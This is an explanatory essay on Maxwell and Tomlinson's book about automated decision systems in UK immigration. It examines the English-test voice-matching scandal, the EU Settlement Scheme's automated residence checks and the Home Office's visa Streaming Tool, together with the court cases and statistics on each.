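# Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson's "Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems" (2022)

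## The book's argument and the English-test case

Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson's *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems* (2022) is a short book about the use of automated systems by the Home Office, the UK government department responsible for immigration, borders and policing. An automated system here is any software that makes, recommends or steers an official decision, including simple rule-based software with no machine learning. Maxwell is a barrister at the Victorian Bar in Australia, and Tomlinson was a senior lecturer in public law at the University of York when Bristol University Press published the book on 25 January 2022. They argue that the Home Office has tried out such systems on migrants at unacceptable risk to them, and that government should take a precautionary approach by guarding against the risks before exposing anyone to them.

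The book has five chapters and 130 pages. "The Home Office Laboratory" opens with software that picks out suspected sham marriages. "Testing Systems", the longest chapter at 27 pages, covers voice recognition and English tests. "The Brexit Prototype" examines automated checks on EU citizens applying to stay after Brexit. "Category Errors" examines a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, and "Precautionary Measures" discusses what should change.

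Seven weeks after the book's publication, Maxwell and Tomlinson condensed their argument in *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system*, an article for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) at New York University. The article opens with the sham-marriage software, then describes the position of officials with some sympathy. Immigration staff are often inexperienced and must make many decisions under pressure, applying dense law that keeps changing. The prospect of quicker, cheaper and more consistent decisions is bound to make software appeal to the people in charge.

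The book describes a recurring pattern in which the Home Office deploys a new system to save time and money and to make decisions more accurate. It often has little evidence that the system will do any of this, and it gives little thought to the harm the system might do. The benefits generally go to the government or the non-migrant public, while migrants bear the risk of mistakes. When the system goes wrong, the Home Office does too little to put things right. The courts, whose procedures developed around older kinds of administration, have to "muddle through", and their improvised remedies are often unsatisfactory even when everyone does their best.

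Maxwell and Tomlinson use "experiment" loosely, and as a criticism, to mean that the department uses a system on real people without prior proof that it works. A controlled trial compares people who receive a treatment with similar people who do not, before anyone relies on the result.

Redress, the means of getting a wrong decision corrected, takes several forms. In an administrative review, the Home Office checks its own decision, with no independent judge. In a tribunal appeal, a judge hears the evidence and in effect makes the decision again. In a judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. The Upper Tribunal explained this difference in one of the English-test cases. Immigration appeals normally start in the First-tier Tribunal and then go to the Upper Tribunal.

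### From a voice match to a lost visa

From April 2011 most applicants for student visas had to pass an approved English test. One of these was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), set by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, and administered by private test centres. On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage from two of the centres. Candidates stood aside while fluent speakers took the speaking test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. The Home Office stopped accepting the test and asked ETS to review every TOEIC taken for UK immigration purposes since 2011. The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

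ETS had recordings of the speaking tests, in which candidates answered questions through a headset for twenty minutes. Software compared the recordings with one another to find the same voice under different names, since a paid stand-in would probably sit the test for many people. This did not require knowing what any candidate really sounded like. Two trained listeners in the United States then judged each match independently. ETS marked a result "invalid" only if all the analysis indicated that the same voice had been recorded for more than one candidate.

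The technique was still in a pilot phase on TOEFL, a sister exam, in July 2012, according to Klie's *ETS Adds Voice identification to Increase TOEFL Exam Security* (2012). Nobody had used it on TOEIC before. Nineteen staff with experience of the TOEFL checks started the work, and ETS brought in around 70 more, giving them a training event and an experienced "buddy".

The software flagged 58,464 (88%) of the 66,471 tests taken in the UK and overseas. The listeners confirmed 33,735 of these matches and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. ETS then looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results, but the Home Office could not tell the auditors how many. The outcome for tests taken in the UK was as follows.

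| ETS's verdict | UK tests | Share | Consequence for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: clear evidence of a proxy | 33,663 | 58% | Visa cancelled, pending applications refused, no chance to resit |
| Questionable: inconclusive, for example because the centre had many invalid results | 22,476 | 39% | Existing visa left alone; new test and interview needed to extend it |
| Released: accepted as valid | 2,222 | 4% | None |

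The Home Office matched the names on ETS's lists to its own records and wrote to people with invalid results, telling them they no longer had visas and had to leave the country immediately. At least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left by the end of March 2019, though the auditors caution that some may have left for reasons unconnected with the test. The Home Office had removed 2,468 of the 11,356 by force.

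One case shows how directly a voice match could lead to a refusal. Mr Varkey, one of the appellants in the Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024), is a nurse from India with a degree in English literature. His certificate showed a top score of 200 in a speaking test he took in June 2012. In November 2017, the Home Office refused to extend his permission to stay because ETS's voice software and checks had indicated that a proxy took the test. He asked for an administrative review, and within six weeks the Home Office upheld its decision on the basis of the information from ETS. The review could probably have done little else, since the department did not have the access it needed to check ETS's assessments.

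### How often the match was wrong

For two years the Home Office cancelled visas without any expert opinion on the method. Five officials visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a small number of recordings, but none of them was an expert in the technology. ETS ran no pilot for TOEIC and had no control group, so nobody could measure how often the process wrongly flagged honest candidates. The Home Office later accepted that it should have sought independent advice earlier, according to a passage quoted in *Statement on PAC report* (2019) by Migrant Voice, a charity that campaigned for the students.

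The National Union of Students commissioned the first outside expert opinion in 2015. Its expert suggested that the software might misjudge between 1% and 20% of recordings and that human checks typically had an error rate of up to 30%. In 2016 the Home Office commissioned its own expert, who estimated that well under 1% of people had been wrongly identified. He started from the 2% error rate in ETS's TOEFL pilot, assumed it also applied to TOEIC, and reasoned that the human listeners must have reduced it substantially because they had rejected 42% of the software's matches.

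That last figure has two possible explanations. If only about 2% of the matches were false, the listeners were very cautious and rejected more than 23,000 correct ones. If they were right to doubt most of what they rejected, the software did far worse on TOEIC than on TOEFL, and the 2% is no longer a reliable starting point. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither could listen to a significant number of recordings.

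Others also had doubts about the 1% estimate. Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote in *Letter to Stephen Timms MP* (2019) that there was "considerable uncertainty" in it and that this had not always come across clearly. The MP Martyn Day told the Commons, in Hansard's *TOEIC* (2019), that Professor French, whose estimate it was, had called it valid only "if the results that ETS had given the Home Office were correct".

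Even a small error matters at this scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the 33,663 invalid results were wrong. That would be about 337 tests. At an assumed 3% it would be about 1,010, and at 5% about 1,683. (These are tests; the number of people would be somewhat lower, because some candidates sat more than one.)

The same error rate also makes a larger share of accusations false where fewer people cheat. If the process catches every proxy and wrongly accuses 1% of honest candidates, a centre with 900 proxies in 1,000 tests will have one honest person accused alongside 900 cheats. A centre with 20 proxies in 1,000 tests will have about ten honest people accused alongside 20 cheats, so a third of the accused are innocent. The reliability of a match therefore depends heavily on what else is known about the centre, an issue that became central in the courts.

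There was plenty of other evidence of fraud. By April 2019 courts had convicted 25 people from the groups behind it, and one gang in Manchester had charged around £750 for a test that normally cost £180. At 26 UK centres more than 60% of the results were invalid. Of the invalid speaking tests, 92% had scores typical of fluent speakers, compared with 28% of the tests that ETS cleared. But the auditors also found 100 invalid speaking tests with marks below the level required for study, which is surprising if professional stand-ins took them. The Home Office replied that some visas required only low scores. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating on a large scale had probably taken place, that nobody could say accurately how many innocent people had been affected, and that the department had not tried to find them.

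### What the courts made of it

The Immigration Act 2014 took away students' right to appeal against a refusal of permission to stay. They could still seek judicial review, or make a human rights claim and appeal if the Home Office refused it. Some could appeal only after leaving the country. Even so, by March 2019 tribunals had dealt with around 12,500 appeals from people with a TOEIC flag on their records, and the appellants won 40% of those that went to a hearing.

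Winning an appeal did not necessarily mean that a person was innocent of cheating, because many appeals were decided on family life in Britain. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only 385 of the appeals it lost, all up to September 2016. In 65 of these, the judge accepted that the person had taken the test honestly, and in another 219 the department had failed to prove cheating.

The students won the first leading case, *SM and Qadir* (2016). In McCloskey's ruling, the Upper Tribunal found that the Home Office had produced only just enough evidence to require an answer from the accused. After considering all the evidence, it found that the Home Office had not proved dishonesty on the balance of probabilities, given the "multiple frailties" of its general evidence and what the two men had told the tribunal.

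*Ahsan*, decided in December 2017, was about where people could fight their cases. The Court of Appeal restated the point in 2018, saying that an appeal from abroad is not an effective remedy for someone accused of cheating who needs to give oral evidence and cannot do so by video link. Garden Court Chambers' *Migrants accused of cheating in English language test have in-country right* (2017), a note by the chambers of Ahsan's barrister, presents the ruling as giving people a right to challenge the accusation from inside the UK. Ben Amunwa, a lawyer who had followed the litigation on his blog, welcomed the ruling but expected long and complicated fallout. The ruling came late, after the same court had held out-of-country appeals to be adequate in July 2015 and after at least 8,000 people had left within two years of the Home Office flagging them. The book's picture of courts muddling through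 seems fair here.

The next major ruling is less favourable to the book's argument. By then a cross-party group of MPs had held its own inquiry and published the APPG on TOEIC (2019) report. Its main finding, as the immigration law site EIN reported, was that the evidence against the students was "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe". Two Indian nationals hoped to use the report to reopen the whole question, but they lost in the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), decided on 25 March 2022. The tribunal could not admit the report because of parliamentary privilege, and admitted only a record of what three experts had told the MPs.

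The tribunal considered two questions in the case against each person. The first was whether the voice on a recording also appeared under other names. The judges accepted that the false positive rate might be 1%, or possibly 3%, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure. They attributed the 1% to another expert, Dr Harrison, and the 3% to French, which is hard to reconcile with what Day told the Commons. The second question was whether the recording really belonged to the person accused. The files used for analysis had lost their original data on time and place. Professor Sommer, an expert witness for one of the appellants, listed ways in which a mix-up could have happened, but had no evidence that one had. The judges answered that ETS handles 50 million tests a year without a reputation for confusing its candidates, and that nobody had an obvious reason to replace an honest entry with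 a proxy's unless the candidate was paying for it.

Much of this reasoning depends on where the appellants took their tests. Both had certificates from centres that the tribunal called "fraud factories", where a match is very likely to be right, as at the first of the two imaginary centres above. The judges found the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" to call for an answer, expressly departing from the view in *SM and Qadir* that it was only narrowly sufficient. The burden of proof stayed with the Home Office, but an appellant's bare denial would rarely be enough. The judges did not believe either appellant. Neither had claimed that the voice on the recording was their own, so the tribunal never had to judge a match that a candidate disputed.

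*DK and RK* came out two months after the book and eleven days after the article. It weakens any claim that the technology in the English-test case did not work. On the best evidence a court has heard, the process was good at finding repeated voices, and most of the people it picked out had probably cheated. The case was already an imperfect fit for the book's pattern, because ETS ran the software, the Home Office turned to it in response to a real fraud, and Harrison thought that automatic sorting followed by human checks was the only reasonable way to handle so many recordings.

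The charge that the Home Office acted first and looked for proof afterwards still stands. The tribunal wrote that the department's evidence had a "stumbling and insecure beginning", and it ruled on the evidence as it stood in 2021, which officials did not have when they began cancelling visas in 2014. It also declined to consider whether anyone other than the two appellants was at fault. An error rate of 1% to 3% still means hundreds of wrong results, and the people affected must now credibly answer an accusation about a test they took a decade or more ago. Listening to the recordings is the obvious safeguard, but ETS did not release them at first, and it told one student that it had destroyed the data on his exam after two years.

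A correct match could also lead to a false accusation. In *Varkey & Joseph* the Upper Tribunal examined evidence that some centres had used hidden rooms. In one version of the fraud, candidates sat a real test in the open room while proxies sat the same test in the hidden room, and the centre sent only the proxies' answers to ETS. An honest candidate might never have known. The judges accepted that this was possible, but held that this did not make it probable and that the simpler frauds, which needed the candidate's cooperation, were widespread.

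The Home Office told Parliament, in an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, that it saw no reason after *DK and RK* to make any major change in its approach. The cases continue, and in August 2025 the Upper Tribunal heard one about a test dated June 2012. In another Upper Tribunal case that year, the parties disputed whether a judge could infer from a possible 1% error that some of the accused must be innocent.

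Some of the former students now want compensation. *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (Williams, 2026), a High Court judgment of June 2026, involves three linked claims for damages under data protection law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Two of the three claimants had already defeated the cheating allegation in the First-tier Tribunal. The judgment concerns their attempt to strike out parts of the Home Office's defences before any trial.

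## Automated residence checks in the EU Settlement Scheme

The book's next case concerns people who already had the right to live in the UK and who, unlike the students in the English-test case, were not accused of any wrongdoing. In *The Brexit Prototype*, Tomlinson (2022) begins with one of them, Richard Bertinet, a chef who has lived in the country since 1988, runs a well-known cookery school in Bath and has written award-winning recipe books. After the Brexit referendum of 2016, he needed a new legal basis for staying. Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, said that getting one would be as easy as opening an online account with the fashion retailer LK Bennett. The Home Office at first refused him settled status, the permanent permission to live in the UK that normally follows five years' continuous residence.

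More than four million people were in Bertinet's position. Under EU free movement rules, they had never needed the Home Office's permission to live in the UK, and nobody had an exact count of them. The department already decided about 3.5 million immigration applications a year, mostly by having a caseworker read a form and its attached papers. It now had to register millions more people, most of them by 30 June 2021, and it set up the EU Settlement Scheme to do so. The scheme opened fully on 30 March 2019. Anyone with less than five years' residence would get pre-settled status, a five-year permission with weaker rights to benefits and housing help.

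### From a National Insurance number to a row of ticks

An applicant first proves their identity, usually by scanning a passport with a phone app, and then fills in an online form. Entering a National Insurance number, which links a person to their tax and benefits, starts the residence check. *Quick and Uneasy Justice* (Tomlinson, 2019) describes the steps that follow. The system sends the number, name and date of birth to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles most benefits. Software at each body finds the matching person and returns their records, such as pay, employers and tax returns from HMRC, and benefit types and dates from DWP. A Home Office program, which the department calls its "business logic", converts these records into months of residence.

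According to the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance on the check, the program starts at the application date and works backwards through seven tax years. Some of the counting rules are generous. Any month with a payslip or a qualifying benefit counts in full, even if the only record is one weekly payslip. A self-assessment tax return showing income from self-employment counts for the whole tax year. Continuity breaks only if more than six months in any twelve-month period have no record. In one of the Home Office's worked examples, an applicant has a record in every other month for five years and needs no further evidence. In another, the applicant qualifies based on the years 2013 to 2017, although the check found nothing for 2018.

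Five full years of residence indicates settled status, and a shorter period indicates pre-settled status. Applicants who disagree with the result, or whose check finds nothing, can upload documents for the missing months. A caseworker then decides. The caseworker sees a grid of months, each marked with a tick or a dash, but not the person's employer, income or benefits. According to the guidance, the Home Office will not refuse anyone solely because of the check. Applicants can choose whether to give a National Insurance number.

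A month can show a dash even if the applicant was in the UK. An employer may have misspelt a name or never registered the worker for tax, or a couple may have claimed a benefit in the other partner's name. The Home Office will not tell applicants why a month shows a dash, arguing that an explanation could help identity thieves.

Some blanks arose because the check did not use all of HMRC's records. It left out data on child benefit, child tax credit and working tax credit. Tomlinson pointed out that women are more likely to receive these payments, and so more likely to fail the check. The privacy campaign group medConfidential also listed voluntary National Insurance contributions and income from business partnerships as omissions in its report *Automated data checks in the EU Settlement Scheme* (2019).

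The same report called for the Home Office to publish its business logic. The guidance, first published two months later, met part of that demand by setting out the counting rules. It does not cover medConfidential's other questions, such as how the department had tested the program and how often the matching failed.

The Home Office does not keep the tax and benefit data behind a result. In their briefing *EU Settled Status Automated Data Checks*, the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA) and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group objected that the department has a legal duty to give reasons for its decisions and needs records to do so. Deleting the data protects applicants' privacy, but it also makes it hard to find out later why the program left a particular month blank.

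### One applicant under two rules

The Home Office changed the counting rule on 9 April 2026 for people who already hold pre-settled status. An invented applicant shows the difference. Elena moved to Leeds in autumn 2020 and received pre-settled status the next year. The 60 months from April 2021 to March 2026 look like this:

- From April 2021 to March 2022 she has a payslip every month (12 months).
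- From April to November 2022 she looks after a sick parent at home, lives on her partner's wages and claims no benefits (8 blank months).
- From December 2022 to March 2026 she is back at work and has a payslip every month (40 months).

Under the original rule, eight blank months within twelve break her continuous residence. The count starts again in December 2022 and has reached 40 months, 20 short of the 60 she needs. She could send documents for any two of the blank months, which would leave only six and restore her continuous residence. Otherwise she would have to wait until the end of November 2027. The new rule requires only 30 months of tax or benefit records in the last 60. She has 52, so she can receive settled status without applying.

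Elena never left the UK, so her residence was legally continuous. The original check treated it as broken because it used payslips to measure presence. The table shows where the two rules give different results for someone who has records in every other month of the 60.

| Blank months | Months with records | Original rule | Rule from 9 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap of 6 | 54 | Settled | Settled |
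| One gap of 8 (Elena) | 52 | Documents needed | Settled |
| One gap of 30 | 30 | Documents needed | Settled |
| One gap of 31 | 29 | Documents needed | No automatic upgrade |

The new rule is never stricter over the same 60 months. Anyone who satisfied the old one had records in at least six months of each year, so at least 30 in five years. But the old check went back seven tax years, and the new one goes back only five years. Someone with a payslip every second month for five years, then none for two years, would have passed the old check. Only 18 of those payslips fall within the last 60 months, so the new check would not upgrade them.

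### Tomlinson's warning and the results

*Quick and Uneasy Justice*, which Tomlinson wrote for the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argues that the scheme accelerated a trend towards quick decisions that sacrifice important safeguards. He called it "a giant experiment in administrative justice" and expected it to widen the gap between people's experiences of the same process. Those with tidy records would get an answer within days, while the rest would go through a slower system of documents, caseworkers and challenges. He also acknowledged the benefits of speed and low cost. He presented no new empirical evidence, but offered the report as a framework for gathering some.

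To work out what might go wrong, he adapted a list of grievances by the scholar Michael Adler and arrived at six types:

- **Wrong or unreasonable decisions.** Records may be incomplete, and a caseworker may trust the computer over the applicant's own evidence.
- **Errors and poor treatment by staff.** Automation adds technical faults. In the trials, the app flagged passports from one EU country as fraudulent because that country had not adopted an international data standard.
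- **Delay.** An HMRC system failure one weekend led to applicants receiving a "not found" message.
- **Poor information.** It is hard to give someone proper reasons when the logic of the check is secret.
- **An inadequate service.** At first the app worked only on Android phones, and children rarely have the tax or benefit records that the check needs.
- **Objections to the policy itself.** Some people thought that EU citizens should simply register a right they already had, and others objected to departments sharing personal data.

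The Home Office had tested this system before relying on it, unlike in the English-test case. It ran three trials between August 2018 and March 2019, made about 216,000 decisions in them and refused nobody. In the second trial, 84% of the cases were "straightforward", meaning that the automated check was enough or that the applicant already held proof of permanent residence. However, the first two trials drew mainly on health, social care and university staff, who are likely to have regular payslips. The Home Office warned that the first trial's results could not be used to predict how all 3.5 million people would fare.

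The second trial produced no refusals, but the results of its administrative reviews deserve more attention. By mid-January 2019, eleven people had asked for a review and received an answer. All of them had been given pre-settled status and thought they should have had settled status, and ten were right. Eleven cases are too few to establish much about the error rate, but they show what kind of error to look for. An applicant with a patchy record may accept pre-settled status without realising that two more documents would have secured settled status, and the official figures will count that as a grant.

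Tomlinson concedes in his chapter that the scheme worked quickly for many people once it opened. Tomlinson and Welsh (2019) reported that 73% of applicants had not had to send any proof of residence. This figure emerged only because the Advertising Standards Authority had investigated a misleading advert for the scheme, and Tomlinson and Welsh complained that the Home Office was collecting far more data than it published.

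*EU Settlement Scheme Statistics* (2026), compiled by the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, gives these outcomes for the 8.84 million applications concluded by 30 June 2026.

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled status | 4.48 million | 50.7% |
| Pre-settled status | 2.90 million | 32.8% |
| Refused | 841,000 | 9.5% |
| Invalid, withdrawn or void | 623,000 | 7.0% |

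These figures count applications, and many people have made more than one. The Home Office estimates that 6.45 million people have applied and that about 5.8 million of them have received a status. The number of refusals does not measure how well the residence check works, because it includes family members who could not prove a relationship and others whose cases had little to do with tax records. The figures also do not show how many people received pre-settled status when they qualified for settled status.

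Delays in the scheme support Tomlinson's prediction of a widening gap more than the grant rate does. The Home Office made 58% of its decisions up to June 2022 within a month, but only 28% of those between July 2025 and March 2026. At the end of March 2026, 14,889 people had been waiting for more than two years. The department had promised to complete administrative reviews within 28 days, but most took between two and three years. It cleared the last of them in June 2026, more than two years after it stopped accepting new ones. More than 33,000 appeals were waiting in the tribunal by March 2026, four times as many as two and a half years earlier. Between 30% and 50% of appeals succeed each quarter, though the rate has been falling. The automated check is only one of many causes of these delays, which affect the people it does not help.

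Juverdeanu (2024), in *The EU Settlement Scheme*, describes the scheme as part of an accelerating use of algorithms in immigration decisions, and the data checks as an essential and mandatory step. The Home Office, however, says that applicants can skip the check by leaving out their National Insurance number, though they must then find documents themselves. Building on that article, Juverdeanu and Yong (2026) argue in *The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme* that checking for a continuous record of work and benefits disadvantages migrant women in low-paid, irregular jobs, because women more often interrupt paid work to care for others. In its equality impact assessment of November 2020, the Home Office accepted that the scheme could disadvantage women but considered this proportionate to the aim of an efficient process.

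The argument is plausible, and Elena's eight months illustrate it. But Juverdeanu and Yong worked from policy documents and labour market data, and say they could not measure the effect because the Home Office did not regularly publish figures by sex. The Home Office has since added applicants' sex to its published tables, so researchers can begin to compare outcomes.

### Automatic upgrades and removals

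In January 2025 the Home Office began converting pre-settled status into settled status without an application, at first using the old rule on gaps. From July 2025 applicants could qualify with 30 months' residence in the last 60, and in April 2026 the Home Office adopted a version of the same test for automated conversions. Its *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) presents the change as a way to give more people settled status.

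So far it has not had that effect. The system had made 115,770 automatic grants by 30 June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many Indefinite Leave … grants have been issued in the UK?* (2026). It made only 11,950 of these from April to June, when the new rule applied for most of the period, compared with roughly 17,000 in the previous three months. The Home Office has not said how many people it considered, as the3million points out, so it may have checked fewer people, or fewer of them may have passed. Most people still have to apply. In the year to June 2026, 214,038 repeat applicants received settled status, while 78,210 people received it automatically.

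About 1.2 million people still held pre-settled status at the end of June, though some of them have probably left the country. The system cannot upgrade the following groups:

- EEA citizens with fewer than 30 months of tax or benefit records in the last 60
- people who have since obtained another UK immigration status
- family members from outside the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway)
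- family members of any nationality who joined a relative under the scheme
- children under 18
- people with other eligibility requirements, such as those whose right to stay depends on caring for a child

In March 2026, 21% of people with pre-settled status were relatives who had joined someone in the UK after 2020. When the system cannot upgrade someone to settled status, the Home Office extends their pre-settled status by five years, and they can still apply for settled status themselves.

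Since 9 April 2026 the Home Office has also used the same tax and benefit check as the first step towards removing people's status. If the check does not establish that a person qualifies for settled status, the Home Office may examine its travel records for signs of a long absence. It is starting with people who appear to have been abroad for the last five years. A blank tax record, which once led only to a request for documents, can now lead to an investigation. Officials must contact the person and invite evidence, and a caseworker must consider whether removing status would be proportionate, taking account of matters such as age, health and the reasons for the absence. The person can appeal. These protections depend partly on the person seeing a message sent to the email address or phone number on their immigration account. By late August the Home Office had begun removing status but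 had not published any numbers.

A separate policy, with fewer protections, applies when the Home Office decides that it granted someone pre-settled status by mistake. It lets the status expire instead of extending or upgrading it. *What to do if the Home Office says your EUSS status was granted in error* (2026), by the3million, cites a minister's figure of 1,473 individuals up to 30 June 2026. *IMA continues to raise concerns over EUSS status granted in error* (2026), a statement by the Independent Monitoring Authority, the official watchdog for these citizens' rights, objects that the policy removes residence rights for reasons the Brexit agreements do not allow, and without a right of appeal. The authority is still trying to establish how the Home Office identifies the cases, and nothing published so far shows that software selects them. In 2019, medConfidential asked what would happen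 to someone who received settled status because of a mistake in the business logic. Under the current policy, a person whose settled status the Home Office considers a mistake cannot sponsor a relative under the scheme. Legal action by the3million against the policy has begun.

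## The tool that sorted visa applications by risk

Robtel Neajai Pailey, a Liberian academic at the London School of Economics, has applied for British visas since 2006 as a tourist, a student and a skilled worker. Her applications from the United States, where she is a permanent resident, were expensive and somewhat intrusive but went fairly smoothly. When she applied from Ghana in 2018, no one at the Home Office, the British High Commission or the local visa application centre seemed to know how far her application had got or where her passport was. She had to cancel another trip at her own expense, and she asked for a refund of the fee but did not get one.

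Tomlinson (2022) begins *Category Errors*, the book's chapter on visas, with Pailey's story. She is convinced that the poor service was racially motivated and had to do with the continent she applied from. Tomlinson writes that the true reason will remain a mystery, but he offers the Streaming Tool as one possible explanation. The Home Office used this tool from 2015 to August 2020 to rate visa applications for risk. A high-risk rating led to closer scrutiny, which could have caused a delay but would not explain a missing passport.

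### From yes-or-no questions to a colour

David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), gave an early public description of the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), which followed applications through two Home Office decision-making centres. Applicants filled in an online form, then gave fingerprints and submitted their documents at a visa application centre. An assistant entered the details, and the tool ran them through a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ended in a colour rating. Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had complied with visa conditions before. Amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made a refusal look more likely. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa.

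Managers told Bolt that they fed the tool data on known immigration abuse, such as breaches of visa conditions by people who had entered the UK. The Home Office (2020) later explained in more detail that the tool combined a list of nationalities approved by ministers, risk data from immigration intelligence, and local factors that intelligence and visa staff had agreed on. When someone at Croydon temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber, and officers took longer to deal with them.

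These are Croydon's figures for visit visas in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions it expected from each officer per day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 5.6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 12.0 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 16.8 |

The last column assumes a seven-hour working day spent entirely on decisions. Officers had less time in practice, since those at Croydon also did their own photocopying, which the targets did not allow for. At Istanbul's busiest, officers averaged 137 visit visa decisions each per day, or about three minutes per decision.

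Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. An accurate tool would produce such a gap by putting the weakest applications in red, but so could a tool that assigned colours at random, if officers searched the red files for faults and approved the green ones with little scrutiny. A manager who saw the refusal rates might then conclude that the tool worked. The gap does not establish racial bias either, because the figures are not broken down by nationality and applicants may differ in ways that the Immigration Rules treat as relevant, such as their finances.

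A better test would be to have officers decide a sample of applications without seeing the colour. Tracking what visa holders do after they arrive would also help, but only partly, because nobody can observe whether someone refused a visa would have gone home on time.

Over the same two months, however, Croydon approved 72% of the applications to settle in the UK that were rated red and only 62.5% of those rated amber. Officers were evidently not just following the colours, but if the tool ranked risk correctly, red applications should have been approved less often than amber ones. Bolt does not give the number of applications behind these percentages, so they may be based on few cases.

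### How a rating can influence a decision

Bolt was concerned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. An officer who opens a red file already has a reason to distrust the applicant, while an officer who has less than six minutes to spend on a green file is unlikely to find a reason for doubt.

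The checks on officers' work did not counter this. Managers had to review decisions that went against the tool's rating, such as refusing an application rated green or approving one rated red. If the tool wrongly rated an honest applicant red and the officer refused the application, nobody had to look at it again unless it came up in general quality checks. Croydon could not keep up with even these limited reviews. It had five managers instead of the agreed eight, and its officers made more than 3,600 visit visa decisions against the rating in two months.

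Some evidence suggests that the colours did influence people. Managers appeared to use the rating to defend decisions that inspectors disputed. In 13 of the approved Croydon applications that inspectors sampled, officers gave their reasons in much the same pasted paragraph, which recorded a green rating and low risk but nothing specific to the applicant. Years later a manager told Bolt's successor that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue" (Neal 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*).

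The manager exaggerated about red applications, since Croydon had approved almost half of them in early 2017. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, published in February 2020, also found that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. They assessed each one, tested the evidence where necessary and were comfortable recommending a visa. The inspectors were less sure that every green application received individual attention, because staff at Croydon put the approval rate for these at 99.5%. The evidence of confirmation bias is therefore strongest for green applications, where the bias helped applicants. This is still unequal treatment, since applicants the tool rated red did not get the same benefit of the doubt.

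Critics also alleged that the tool contained feedback loops, in which a system's results become part of the data it uses later. In an invented example, Countries A and B each have 10,000 applicants a year, and 500 from each (5%) send forged documents. A nationality goes on the high-risk list if officers refuse more than 3% of its applicants for deception, and Country A is already on it.

- Officers spend 17 minutes on each application from Country A and catch 80% of the forgeries. They refuse 400 people, or 4%, so Country A stays on the list.
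- They spend under six minutes on each application from Country B and catch 40% of the forgeries. They refuse 200 people, or 2%, so Country B stays off it.

The same thing happens every year, even though applicants from the two countries are equally honest. No officer in the example has refused anyone wrongly. If confirmation bias also leads officers to refuse some honest people from Country A, the gap will grow.

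It is harder to say how far the real tool behaved like this. Breaches of visa conditions are detected after a person has arrived, so they do not depend on refusals in the same way. But Bolt also found that staff regularly updated the tool using feedback from the officers who made the decisions, which could create a feedback loop.

### A challenge that ended without a ruling

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. *The use of Artificial Intelligence by the Home Office to stream visa applications* (Engeda, 2019), an article for the law firm Kingsley Napley, mentions press reports of the action in November 2019. The claimants argued that the tool discriminated by race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010, and that its feedback loops made it irrational. In public law, a decision or policy is irrational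 if no reasonable public body could have adopted it.

The Act's definition of race includes nationality, so treating an applicant worse because of nationality would normally be unlawful. But the Act lets a minister authorise officials to examine applicants of listed nationalities more closely, and such an authorisation was in force while the Home Office used the tool. The discrimination claim would therefore probably have depended on whether the authorisation covered what the tool did, not just on whether the tool used nationality.

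Outsiders could not judge this because the list of nationalities was secret. Bolt, the chief inspector, recommended in his February 2020 inspection report that the Home Office publicly explain the tool in as much detail as possible. The Home Office formally accepted the recommendation, but it pointed to a minister's speech and letter from the previous summer and declined to release anything more about its methods and data. It argued that disclosure would help people manipulate the system and would damage relations with other countries. Bolt replied, in ICIBI's *Inspection report published* (2020), that most applicants only want to know how to make a successful application, and that being "cryptic" would fuel concerns about bias.

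The Home Office stopped using the tool from 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled on the claims. It said it did not accept the allegations. According to Relocate Magazine, the department promised to redesign its systems that autumn and, in the meantime, to use personal attributes such as previous travel instead of nationality. Senior managers later acknowledged to Neal's inspectors that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach. They added that it was a good time to change systems because the pandemic had cut the number of applications.

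The claimants won a practical victory, and won it sooner than the students in the English-test cases did. But whether the tool was lawful remains undecided, and people refused after a red rating gained no finding they could use in their own challenges.

### Four attributes, then nationality again

Under the interim system, staff read each application form and checked it for four attributes:

- travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in the Schengen area or the European Economic Area, in the last five years
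- spending by the applicant on the trip of no more than 10% of their annual income
- two years in work, for the applicant or the person paying for them
- a planned stay of less than a month

An application with at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to a junior official, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one.

None of the four conditions is about nationality, but an applicant's chance of meeting some of them varies with it. Two applicants might both have steady jobs, have never been to Europe and want to spend £900 on a fortnight in London. One earns £30,000 a year in Dubai, and that application meets three of the conditions and counts as non-complex. The other earns £6,000 a year in Accra. The trip would cost 15% of that income, so the application meets only two conditions and counts as complex.

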